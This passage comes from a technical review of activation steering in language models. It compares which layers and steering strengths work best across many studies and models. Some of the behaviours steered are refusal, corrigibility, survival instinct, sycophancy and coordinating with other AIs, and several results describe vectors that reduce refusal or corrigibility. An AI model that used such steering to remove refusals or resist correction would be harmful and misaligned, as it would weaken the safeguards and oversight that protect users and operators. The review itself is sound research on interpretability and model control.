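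The paper also describes the length of the stream as a factor that scales the force of each coefficient. If the experiment multiplied the vector by that length, the push and the stream were both 2.5 times longer at layer 24, so η was the same at both layers. The relative push was not stronger at layer 24 on either reading. The collapse may mean that steering disrupts the model more easily so close to the output, or it may have another cause that the experiment did not isolate.

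The 9B result instead suggests that the steering was too weak. Khan and colleagues note that the features that missed the threshold still reduced refusal substantially at a coefficient of −20. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their classifier looks for phrases such as "I cannot" and so counts broken text as a failure to refuse. In a check on 160 answers, it found only 57.5% of the refusals, and at a coefficient of 20 it agreed with an independent judge only half the time. By missing refusals, the classifier could also hide successful steering at large positive coefficients, which would particularly affect layers that need them.

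The layers also had different SAEs and features, so the table does not compare the same directions at several depths. The contrast between layers was much smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, where all 300 features reached the threshold at both layers tested, with an average coefficient of 6.1 at a relative depth of 0.47 and 6.7 at 0.72.

The study's main finding is that, within a layer, features whose directions lie close to many others usually needed smaller coefficients. If two directions have a cosine similarity of c, adding α times the first also moves the stream by αc along the second, so neighbours related to refusal add to the effect of steering a feature. The rank correlation between this crowding and the coefficient needed was −0.55 at layer 20 of the 9B model and −0.33 at layer 36. In the 2B model, it was −0.29 at layer 20, −0.51 at layer 22 and indistinguishable from zero at layer 24. Khan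 and colleagues interpret this as a signal that fades near the output, although in the 2B model it strengthened first. They recommend calibrating the coefficients separately for each layer in future work.

### Reading a sweep with unmatched strength

Suppose a sweep adds a unit vector with a coefficient of 10 at every layer, while r rises from 50 to 200, so η falls to a quarter of its initial value. If steering is weaker at the late layer, the concept may matter less there, or the added vector may be too small. If steering is stronger there despite the lower η, the late layer is more sensitive to that vector. An unmatched sweep can therefore support a conclusion about depth when steering is stronger where η is lower, but it provides little evidence when steering and η fall together.

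Plotting a full trade-off curve for each layer largely removes the problem. Replacing α with η rescales the horizontal axis of a plot of steering against strength, but it doesn't change the height of the peak. It doesn't change the trade-off curve at all, because neither score on the curve depends on the unit of strength. Matching strength across layers matters most when a sweep uses one coefficient, or a short list of them, at every layer.

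Wu, Zhao and Chen report a trend across model sizes, rather than layers, that depended on such choices. Steering seemed to get steadily stronger as Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters when the tests used raw vectors, one fixed layer and coefficient, and a score based on the first token. Correcting any one of these choices removed the clear trend. With a better score, even raw vectors at a fixed setting showed no significant trend, so the unit was only part of the problem.

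### Equal pushes with unequal effects

Matching η removes one difference between layers but leaves differences in the rest of the network. When Wu, Zhao and Chen set η to 1 at several depths in four models, the effect rose with depth and peaked in the late layers. In a separate search over layer and strength, every Qwen3 model scored highest at a relative depth of about 0.8, the deepest of the three tested. Their score compares the probabilities of words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", and may favour late layers, where a vector acts more directly on the choice of word. They caution that equal relative strength does not necessarily affect the model equally at different layers.

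The architecture gives reasons to expect the same push to have different effects at different layers. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) notes that rescaling shrinks a change of fixed size more when the residual stream has a large norm, while the weight matrices that follow can enlarge it. The final effect depends on the product of many such factors, and an early push passes through more of them than a late one. *Chaos in reason* (2026) tracked small changes to a token through a language model and found that they grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off and then shrank in the last layers. Those changes all started at the input, so the result does not measure how much each layer amplifies a steering vector.

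Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers in Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed, and almost none on the computations for later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very end, but it still had a large effect on the prediction of the current token. This suggests that a steering vector added at an early layer can alter information the model reuses, while one added at a late layer with equal η mostly alters the next token, although skipping a layer is not the same as adding a steering vector.

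Researchers can instead match layers by how much steering degrades the model's output. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) studied this degradation in a simplified model and tested their predictions on eleven language models, using cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, as the measure. When the steering coefficient α is near 0, cross-entropy rises roughly in proportion to α², so doubling a small coefficient about quadruples the increase. At very large coefficients, the steering vector outweighs everything else in the stream, and the output no longer depends on the prompt. They suggest finding the largest coefficient that doesn't clearly break the text, then searching below it for the strongest effect within a set limit on quality loss.

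Repeating that procedure at every layer would give each layer its own range of coefficients, and layers could then be compared at the same increase in cross-entropy. Unlike η, this method accounts for amplification and damping, but it requires many more runs than measuring the length of the stream.

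## Layer-by-layer tests of behaviour in text models

Vectors for behaviours such as refusal or corrigibility usually work best a little before the middle of a text model. The clearest exceptions are one Qwen model, where the best layers come later, and Gemma models without instruction training, where a style vector worked best near the input. Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and several sweeps used the same coefficient at every layer. Relative depth is calculated with layers counted from 0, so layer 13 of a 32-layer model is at 13/31 = 0.42.

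### The first sweeps

Turner and colleagues tested steering towards a topic, rather than a behaviour, at each layer of GPT-2 XL. They subtracted the model's activations for a blank prompt from its activations for "weddings", and added the difference with a coefficient of 1 while the model continued the sentence "I went up to my friend and said". For each layer, they generated 200 continuations of 40 tokens and checked them for words related to weddings. The vector already worked at the first layer, and its effect grew until layer 6 and then declined. At layer 6, over 90% of continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

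Layer 6 of 48 is at a relative depth of only 0.13. The target may partly explain why this layer is so early, since a model can mention weddings without working out anything abstract about the prompt. The score also counts words, so a nonsensical continuation that repeats "wedding" would still score well. Turner and colleagues searched between layers 6 and 24 for most of their other vectors and describe the middle layers as the most effective.

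They also tested how much the earlier layers contribute to a vector. An "Anger" minus "Calm" vector taken from layer 20 and added there with a coefficient of 10 made the model abusive. When they instead added the difference between the two words' embeddings at layer 20, the text became at most slightly angrier. The difference between the two words' activations just before layer 2 had a clearer effect, although some of the continuations were friendly. Turner and colleagues conclude that much of the vector's effect comes from the processing in layers 0 and 1. But they also found that the norm of the residual stream grows substantially between layers 0 and 2, so the embedding difference may have been too small to matter at layer 20. Rescaling the vectors to the same norm would have separated the two explanations.

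Panickssery and colleagues ran the first large sweep of behaviours. They tested steering at every layer of two Llama 2 Chat models, one with 7 billion parameters (32 layers) and one with 13 billion (40 layers), using coefficients of −1 and 1. They used 50 test questions for each of seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preferring immediate rewards (myopic reward) and coordinating with other AIs. The effect was largest around layer 13 in the smaller model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one, a relative depth of 0.36 to 0.42.

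The effects on different behaviours peaked at similar layers but varied greatly in size. At layer 13 of the larger model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it was meant to raise it.

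### Adding a vector at a different layer

A normal CAA sweep changes both the vector and the layer where it is added, because each layer receives a vector taken from that same layer. A layer could do badly because its vector is poor or because the rest of the network makes little use of the change. To separate these explanations, Panickssery and colleagues took the vectors from layer 13 of the 7B model and added them at other layers. The vectors still worked, and at some earlier layers they had a larger effect than at layer 13. The effect dropped steeply around layer 17.

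Steering vectors may have a larger effect at earlier layers partly because the residual stream usually has a smaller norm there, so a vector of the same size is stronger relative to it. This explains the steep drop less convincingly, because even at GPT-2 XL's growth rate of 4.5% per layer, the norm would be only 19% larger four layers later. Later layers may also represent the behaviour in a different direction. Vectors from distant layers are less similar, but their similarity falls more slowly in the second half of the network, where the transferred vectors stop working.

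Panickssery and colleagues suggest that by this point the model has already used the information to compute something else, so changing it has little effect. This explanation fits the result fairly well. But they caution that they searched for the best layer using a single multiplier and only then tried other multipliers at that layer, which could have skewed the choice of layer.

Vectors from the Llama 2 base model, which has no chat training, also worked in the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15. The chat model therefore seems to have kept much of the base model's representation of these behaviours in the layers where steering works best.

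### Larger models and more behaviours

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, repeated the sweep on the Instruct versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They measured the change in the percentage of questions answered in line with the target behaviour, averaged over targets that included personality traits, honesty and power-seeking. The effect peaked at layer 15 of 32 in the smaller model and layer 29 of 80 in the larger one, at relative depths of 0.48 and 0.37. Vectors built from 160 examples gave almost the same curves as vectors built from 800, so the location of the peak does not seem to depend on a very large dataset.

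A bigger concern is that Hao and colleagues chose the strengths for the layer sweep, −1 and 1, arbitrarily, expecting other reasonable strengths to show the same pattern. When they varied the strength, the effect grew up to a strength of about 2 in the 8B model and about 6 in the 70B model. The 70B sweep therefore used only about a sixth of the useful strength, which would have made any layer that needed a higher strength look less effective than it was. The averages also hide any differences in which layer works best for each behaviour.

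The vectors had no obvious effect on a second set of 540 questions, which Hao and colleagues wrote to resemble real use. Some required a choice and others an open-ended answer, and a Llama 3 70B judge rated the replies for behaviour and coherence. The layer sweep used only the original multiple-choice data, so it does not show whether a different layer would have worked better on the new questions.

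Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, covered many more behaviours, using 40 datasets. They tested every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on validation questions and found that the best layer was very consistent across many datasets. They chose layer 13 for Llama and layer 21 of 40 for Qwen, a relative depth of 0.54. Panickssery and colleagues found the same layer for Llama, but the two studies share a method, a model and some data.

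They also found that the vectors often worked much better when the answers showing the behaviour had one particular letter, even though the datasets used A and B equally often for those answers. The letter was B for the corrigibility dataset and A for a dataset about self-awareness. Part of the effect in a multiple-choice sweep may therefore come from how the model chooses a letter, which could have its own best layer.

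### Steering with a limit on lost capability

Raj used one procedure to test CAA in the chat or instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The study covered the same seven behaviours as the original CAA study, and the score was again the share of probability on the answer showing the behaviour. Raj also checked how much of the steering effect remained usable when the model could lose only a little accuracy on other tasks.

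To choose a layer, Raj first tried coefficients of −1 and 1 at every layer and found the one where the two scores differed most. Raj then tested the nine layers centred on this one, with coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. For each layer, Raj added the best gain towards the behaviour to the best gain away from it, and picked the layer with the highest total. Testing several coefficients reduces the problem of relying on a single one, but a layer outside those nine that needed a coefficient of 2 could still have been missed in the first step.

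In the three models with 32 layers (both Llamas and Mistral), the chosen layers ranged from 11 to 16, a relative depth of 0.35 to 0.52. Layer 13 was chosen in 15 of their 21 combinations of model and behaviour. In Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, the chosen layers ranged from 17 to 19, a relative depth of 0.63 to 0.70. The order of behaviours by chosen layer differed between models. Survival instinct had the earliest chosen layer of the seven behaviours in Llama 2, but the latest in Mistral and Qwen2.5. This makes it hard to argue that each behaviour has a natural depth.

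In a separate test, Raj kept the relative steering strength at 0.20 across layers, steered one behaviour and measured the change in another. The test covered every pair of behaviours at seven relative depths between 0.25 and 0.75. The average size of the change was about 0.036 at a depth of 0.42 (layer 13 in the 32-layer models) and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths. Differences in relative strength are therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the peak near the middle, although this test measured side effects on other behaviours and averaged over models with different best layers.

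#### The capability budgets

After fixing the layer, Raj chose a coefficient using three benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text). For each coefficient, Raj calculated the change in accuracy on each benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval. A coefficient was allowed only if the lower end of all three intervals showed a drop no larger than a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. For example, a 1-point drop with a lower end of −2.5 would fail the 1-point limit but meet the other two. Raj then used the allowed coefficient with the largest effect on behaviour, or zero if none helped.

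Each setting then faced new questions, with no further tuning. It survived if its effect on behaviour was still clearly above zero and all three benchmarks were still within the budget. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 cases at each budget:

| Budget | Cases with a non-zero coefficient | Survived | Survival rate | Share of all 56 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
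| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

The average behavioural gain over the 109 different non-zero settings was almost the same on the new questions (0.124) as on the validation questions (0.125). At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect on behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the budget.

Some of those failures may be statistical noise, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering corrects the model's answers to 3% of 1,500 questions and makes another 3% wrong. Accuracy has not changed, but the lower end of the confidence interval for the change is more than 1 point below zero, so the setting fails. The increase in survival when the allowed drop rises from 1 point to 3 therefore partly reflects the test's limited precision.

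The budgets also do not show which layer can be steered with the least loss of capability, because Raj selected each layer for its effect on behaviour and checked the benchmarks only afterwards. A neighbouring layer with a slightly smaller effect might have done less damage, or tolerated a larger coefficient within the same budget. Comparing the models does not settle this either. With a 3-point budget, 12 of 14 settings survived in Qwen2.5, which was steered at late layers, and 8 of 14 in Mistral. But the average gain in Qwen2.5 was only 0.081, about half of Mistral's 0.163, and weaker steering would probably do less harm at any depth.

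*Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, 2024), an earlier study, compared the side effects of steering at different layers more directly. The researchers tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat worse at code without harming its handling of ordinary text. Their vector was the average activation for text minus the average for code. At each layer they varied the coefficient and measured how often the model correctly predicted the next token in text and in code. At layer 15, steering could reduce accuracy on code to 60% of normal while keeping accuracy on text at 80% of normal. The vector worked at most layers, but at the worst layers it did about as well as control vectors made by shuffling its values. At layer 0, it favoured code instead. Measuring code accuracy alone would have missed much of this difference between layers, because general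 damage to the model also lowers code accuracy.

#### Matched controls

Any sufficiently large change to the activations could alter a model's answers, so Raj compared each of the 109 settings with three types of control, using 20 vectors of each:

- random vectors with the same length as the steering vector
- vectors built from the same examples, but with the labels of each pair swapped at random
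- random vectors scaled to change the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by about as much as the steering vector did

The average gain was 0.124 with CAA and close to zero with all three controls. Across the 109 settings, CAA beat the 97.5th percentile of random vectors of equal length in 105, of vectors with matched disruption in 92 and of vectors from shuffled labels in 79. The shuffled vectors were probably the hardest to beat because they are built from real differences between the two answers, and random swaps do not always cancel the behaviour completely, which would leave part of the right direction in some of them.

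These controls are good evidence that the vector's direction matters. They provide less evidence about the role of depth, since Raj ran them only at the layers already chosen. Running the same comparison at every layer would show whether the weak layers respond poorly to the behaviour's direction in particular or to any change.

#### Other tasks and open-ended text

The settings chosen for the 3-point budget on the three benchmarks still worsened average performance on other tests. Accuracy on 64 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark fell by an average of 10.2 points, although the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and rose more at higher relative strengths.

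Raj then had the models write open-ended answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the behaviour in each answer from 0 to 4 and was not given the name of the model that wrote it or details of how that model had been steered.

| Behaviour | Steered away | No steering | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
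| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy rose and fell as intended. Refusal was easier to reduce than to increase. Hallucination rose when Raj steered in either direction, which could happen if steering made the models generally less accurate. The averages leave out some of the worst outputs. In Llama 3.1, 7 of the 24 answers steered away from refusal and 5 of the 24 steered towards hallucination were unfinished after 4,096 tokens, and Raj removed these prompts before judging.

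The layers and coefficients came from multiple-choice tests, so it is unclear whether they are wrong for open-ended text or whether the vectors themselves fail there. A layer sweep scored on open-ended answers would help to separate these explanations.

### Exceptions to steering in the middle

The preference for late layers in Qwen2.5 7B does not seem to be due to chance. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) tested a vector for writing with analogies at every layer of 14 models and chose the best layer by the harmonic mean of three scores. In Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, this was layer 18, which Raj's procedure also chose for five of the seven behaviours. The best relative depth was 0.51 in the 14-billion-parameter Instruct version and 0.40 in the 32-billion one, so late layers are not best in all Qwen models.

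The same study found that the best layer differed greatly between base models, which have had no instruction training, and their instruction-tuned versions. In the tuned Gemma 2 models, the best layers were at relative depths of 0.36 to 0.44. In the base models, they were layers 0, 2 and 5, all within the first eighth of the network. In Qwen2.5 32B, the best layer was instead later in the base model (layer 45 of 64) than in the tuned one (layer 25).

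The Gemma result may be less striking than it looks. The best scores were between 1.36 and 1.88 in the base models and between 3.52 and 3.90 in the tuned ones. If a vector works poorly at every layer, its scores may be close together, and small random differences could decide which layer scores highest. When the highest score is low, finding it at an early layer is weak evidence that early layers are a good place to steer.

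Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) ran a much wider test in *Steering off Course*, using up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They did not test CAA. Two of their methods try to replace the worked examples in a prompt with a vector. For instance, if a prompt shows several English words with their antonyms, the model can usually work out that it should give the antonym of the next word. The vector is meant to produce the same result without the examples.

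Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors and task vectors on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and it is added to the residual stream. A task vector is the residual stream at one layer of a prompt with examples, and it replaces the stream at the same layer of a new prompt. They tried every layer, one at a time, and compared the accuracy with that of the same model given five examples.

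With default settings, function vectors exceeded 90% of the five-example accuracy in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. Searching over the number of heads and over strengths from 0.5 to 64 raised this to 52%. Task vectors passed the same threshold in 35% of combinations. Even with the full search, function vectors did not exceed half of the five-example accuracy in 24% of combinations, so no layer worked well in those cases.

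Da Silva and colleagues found that the best layer varied widely between models and tasks, whereas earlier work had reported that the best layers clustered in the early and middle parts of the model. Task vectors often did very well at their best layer but poorly on average across layers, which makes it risky to rely on a default layer. Searching over strength also improved results, which suggests that some apparent failures in earlier studies came from the settings. These tasks have short, definite answers, so the results do not directly contradict the CAA sweeps of broader behaviours. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) likewise reports that, in two small models, vectors for changing a single-word answer had no effect at the middle layer but worked at another layer.

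Expecting the middle layers to work best can also limit what new studies find. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested only layers 10 to 31 in their three models because earlier work had found weaker steering outside that range. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, so this covers relative depths from 0.24 to 0.76. This is a sensible way to save compute, but it cannot reveal an early peak like the one for weddings.

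### Behaviours that resist steering at every layer

Showing that a behaviour cannot be steered at any layer requires a search over layers and coefficients for that behaviour. Most reports of failure are based on a single layer. Tan and colleagues describe many of their 40 behaviours as unsteerable, and in several datasets steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. They had fixed the layers at 13 and 21 before making these measurements and used coefficients between −1.5 and 1.5, but Bas and Novak cite the results as a failure across all layers and strengths.

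Myopic reward was among the behaviours that Tan and colleagues steered least reliably. Hundia and colleagues, who chose the layer separately for each behaviour and tried coefficients of up to 10, raised the share of myopic answers from 0.24 to 0.98 in Gemma 2 9B, from 0.68 to 1.00 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.34 to 0.92 in Qwen3.5 9B. The behaviour can therefore be steered, at least in these models. The two studies used different models and scores, so the choice of layer and coefficient may not account for the whole improvement.

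Bas and Novak also tested only one layer, adding every vector at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. Personality traits scored 90.8 out of 100 with steering and 87.9 with prompting, while imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie scored 51.4 with steering and 89.1 with prompting. They argue that steering can strengthen a disposition but cannot supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. This is plausible, but steering at another layer might have produced better imitations.

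Changing the layer may not make steering more reliable. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) examined 36 behaviours at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering moved about a third of all answers in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Steering worked well for behaviours whose pairs of examples had activation differences pointing in similar directions. For the others, the differences were scattered, so their average represented few of the pairs well. If the differences are just as scattered at every layer, no choice of layer will fix the vector, but the study covered only one layer, so its results don't settle whether this is the case.

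Political sycophancy, in which the model adopts a user's political views, is the best candidate for a behaviour that CAA fails to steer at any layer. Van der Weij and colleagues searched over layers and coefficients for five behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. They rejected any setting where more than 5% of the outputs were invalid answers or where the model gave the same answer over 95% of the time. CAA could steer four of the behaviours in both directions, but its effect on political sycophancy was negligible.

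Raj's results support the same conclusion. Raj built separate vectors for two kinds of sycophancy. The political vector changed the score on political questions by no more than 0.06 in any of the four models, while the vector for questions about research on language technology lowered sycophancy on those questions by 0.13 in Llama 2 and 0.26 in Llama 3.1. Raj used the layers and coefficients already selected for sycophancy as a whole, so the results cover more models but do not include a new search over layers. A political vector built another way, or a test with open-ended answers, could still show a larger effect.

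### Peaks by relative depth

The table lists the best layers from these sweeps. The studies number their layers differently, which can shift a relative depth by about 0.01 to 0.04.

| Model | Layers | Target | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | Words about weddings | 6 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | Seven behaviours | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 40 | Seven behaviours | Usually 14–15 | 0.36–0.38 |
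| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 32 | Average over behaviours | 15 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 80 | Average over behaviours | 29 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32 | Seven behaviours | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 32 | Seven behaviours | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B Chat | 40 | Many behaviours | 21 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 28 | Seven behaviours | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 64 | Analogies | 25 | 0.40 |
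| Gemma 2 9B, base | 42 | Analogies | 5 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 42 | Analogies | 18 | 0.44 |

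## Where a probe reads a concept and where steering changes it

A layer sweep takes a lot of computation, so researchers look for faster ways to choose a layer, such as checking how accurately a linear probe detects the concept at each one. Layers where the probe does badly are usually poor places to steer. But a probe can stay accurate up to the last layers, well past the layers where steering works, so the layer with the most accurate probe is not necessarily the best one for steering, although this is commonly assumed.

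In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a probe on each attention head and steered only at the heads with the most accurate probes, as Bajwa and Poesio recount in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). *Stories in Space* (2026) applied the idea to whole layers and chose layer 9 for steering how a model rates the emotions and genre of a story. Steering at that layer alone did not change the ratings. Probes could detect the change in the model's activations for a few more layers, but then it disappeared. When the researchers steered layers 7 to 14 together, the change lasted to the output.

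### Emotion steering in three multimodal models

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption in three models that accept text, audio and images: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Phi-4-Multimodal and MiniCPM-o-4.5. They chose emotion as the concept because all three kinds of input can express it. Their main dataset has 375 examples, 25 for each combination of input type and emotion (anger, calm, fear, joy or sadness).

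The probes were linear classifiers trained on the residual stream, averaged over the tokens of each example. In Qwen, they were used to find the layer where probes trained on audio or images best recognised the emotion of a text. These probes reached an accuracy of about 0.56, compared with 0.20 for guessing. This is a narrow meaning of "readable", and a probe trained and tested on text could peak at a different layer.

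The steering vector at each layer was the mean activation for the target emotion minus the mean for neutral examples. Wang and colleagues removed the two directions along which the whole dataset varied most, then added the vector at a relative strength of 0.12, so the growth of the residual stream can't explain differences between layers. A separate emotion classifier rated the output, and the steering effect is the rise in the average probability it gave to the target emotion.

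They steered each of Qwen's 28 layers separately, using three emotions and two strengths, and generated 16,800 texts. At the higher strength, joy peaked at layer 18 with an effect of 0.194, anger at layer 17 with 0.079 and sadness at layer 20 with 0.040. The effects were close to zero in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27. The table gives the peaks for all three models, with the correlation between probe accuracy and steering effect across layers:

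| Model | Layers | Probe peak | Relative depth | Steering peak | Relative depth | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 1.00 | 20 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 0.81 | 15 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o | 36 | 10 | 0.29 | 19 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the best layer for probing varies across almost the whole network, while the best layer for steering stays between 0.48 and 0.74 of the network's depth. They recommend choosing a steering layer from this range rather than by probe accuracy.

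### Steering with audio and image inputs

The researchers also steered Qwen's replies to 100 recordings of emotional speech and 102 pictures, adding the vectors at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 simultaneously. They applied the vectors at the end of the prompt and at every generated token, rather than at the image tokens.

| Input | Joy | Sadness | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.549 | 0.101 | 0.166 |
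| Audio | 0.670 | 0.361 | 0.282 |
| Image | 0.334 | 0.162 | 0.179 |

In one example, steering with the joy vector made the description of an angry image celebratory, and the classifier's probability of joy rose from 0.00 to 0.99. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. These results are good evidence that steering can change the emotion of a reply to sound or pictures, but they don't show which layer is best for those inputs, because every test used the same four layers.

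The evidence is much stronger for joy than for the other emotions. In GPT-5.5's ratings of the replies to 150 text prompts, joy rose by 0.246, while sadness and anger each rose by only about 0.02. GPT-5.5's anger ratings also correlated only weakly with the classifier's scores (rank correlation 0.19). Small single-layer effects on anger and sadness are therefore weak evidence about where those emotions are easiest to steer.

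Joy steering barely changed the fluency ratings given by GPT-5.5, but it raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.62 to 8.39. Accuracy on school mathematics problems was 16% without steering and 18% with it, but the 16% baseline was too low for this test to reveal much damage.

### The 26-fold gap

The study's most striking number is a 26-fold difference between steering joy in the middle-to-late layers of Qwen and steering it at the best probe layer. It comes from a test on 30 text prompts:

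| Layers steered | Change in joy | 95% interval | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | 0.019 |

The 26-fold figure compares steering at four layers with steering at one. Each of the four received a push of 0.12 times the stream's length, so the total steering was also much larger. When only one layer is steered in each case, the ratio is about 7. This ratio is also imprecise, because the effect at layer 27 could easily be zero or several times larger than the estimate. If it were 0.10, which is within its interval, layer 18 would be only 1.5 times as effective as layer 27.

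Wang and colleagues argue that where the layers are matters more than how many are steered. Steering layer 18 instead of layer 27 multiplies the effect by about 7, while steering all four layers instead of layer 18 alone multiplies it by 3.6. In absolute terms, however, the extra layers add more (0.40) than the move from layer 27 to layer 18 (0.13). Steering four late layers together, or layer 27 more strongly, would have helped separate the effect of position from that of total steering strength.

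The interval for layer 18 also just includes zero. The full sweep is better evidence for the difference because it used 100 texts per setting, and joy again rose clearly at layer 18 and hardly at all in the last three layers. The comparison with random directions also supports the difference. At layer 18, the joy vector raised joy by 0.22 more than a random direction did, while at layer 27 the two had almost the same effect.

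### How far apart the two curves are

Before extending the sweep to the other models, Wang and colleagues decided to count probing and steering as separate if the correlation between their curves was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. Qwen failed the correlation test at both steering strengths, with values of 0.36 and 0.45, but passed the peak test, with gaps of nine and seven layers. The peak test became the main test for the other models.

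Correlations of 0.36 to 0.55 mean that steering tends to work better at layers with more accurate probes. The relationship is too weak to identify the best layer, but probe accuracy could help rule out poor ones.

The distance between peaks can also exaggerate the separation between probing and steering when one curve is nearly flat. In Qwen, the probe had already reached 95% of its maximum accuracy by layer 20, so small improvements over the last seven layers determined where it peaked. Choosing the layer with the highest probe accuracy would have worked badly here, but choosing the earliest layer within 5% of the best accuracy would have given layer 20, where steering peaked at the higher strength.

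### Whether the models share a steering band

The claim that steering peaks are more stable than probe peaks depends on including MiniCPM-o. Across all three models, the probe peaks are spread much more widely than the steering peaks. Without MiniCPM-o, the probe peaks are 0.19 apart in relative depth and the steering peaks are 0.26 apart.

MiniCPM-o's steering peak is doubtful. When Wang and colleagues added the joy vector at layers 14, 18, 22 and 27, joy rose by only 0.022 (interval −0.064 to 0.122), even though layer 18 is right next to the supposed peak at layer 19. The same kind of test gave a rise of 0.415 in Phi-4. Like the early peaks in the Gemma base models, MiniCPM-o's peak may be due to chance, although a higher steering strength might have revealed a real one.

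Results from other models also fall outside the band. Most of the CAA vectors in the previous section worked best at relative depths below 0.48. Bajwa and Poesio found that steering Llama 3.1 8B had the strongest effects on two behaviours at layers 6 to 10 (relative depths of 0.19 to 0.32). The band may describe emotion steering in Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4, but it is not a reliable default for other models and concepts.

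### The order of events in Qwen

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to investigate why steering peaks at an earlier layer than probing in Qwen. For 90 combinations of prompt and emotion, they recorded the first layer where the word for the target emotion entered the top 50 candidates for the next token. The median was layer 23. The word's median rank was about 10,000 before that layer and jumped to the top two there.

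They describe three stages: steering works best at layer 19, the probe's performance nears its maximum at layer 20, and the model settles on a word at layer 23. On this account, steering works best after the emotion has a stable representation but before the model has chosen its words. By layer 27, a probe can still read the emotion, but a small steering change comes too late to alter the word choice.

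The exact order is less certain than it appears, because the sweep put the combined steering peak at layer 18 for the lower strength and layer 20 for the higher one. The analysis used layer 19. Wang and colleagues had predicted that steering would peak within four layers of where the model commits to a word. Layer 19 only just meets this limit, and layer 18 would miss it. If the peak were at layer 20, it would fall where the probe nears its maximum. They also predicted that the model would commit to a word before the probe neared its maximum, but it did not.

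The account also doesn't fit MiniCPM-o, where the probe worked best nine layers earlier than steering did. For single-word answers, Billa used the logit lens more directly, to predict the layer where steering would work best.

### The two-factor formula

Wang and colleagues turned their explanation into a formula for the steering effect at layer L:

steer(L) ∝ max(0, probe(L) − θ) × max(0, L_max − L − τ)

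The first factor is the amount by which the probe's accuracy exceeds a threshold θ. The second is the number of layers after L, L_max − L, minus a minimum τ, where L_max is the index of the last layer. Either factor is zero if its threshold is not met. The product is large when the concept is already readable and enough layers remain to act on the change.

Suppose a model's last layer is 27, θ is 0.54 and τ is 0. If probe accuracy is 0.56 at layer 15, the formula gives 0.02 × 12 = 0.24. An accuracy of 0.62 at layer 20 gives 0.08 × 7 = 0.56, and an accuracy of 0.64 at layer 25 gives 0.10 × 2 = 0.20. The predicted steering peak is therefore at layer 20, although the probe is more accurate at layer 25. The result at layer 27 is always zero because no layers come after it.

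| Model | θ | τ | Predicted peak | Measured peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.54 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.24 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
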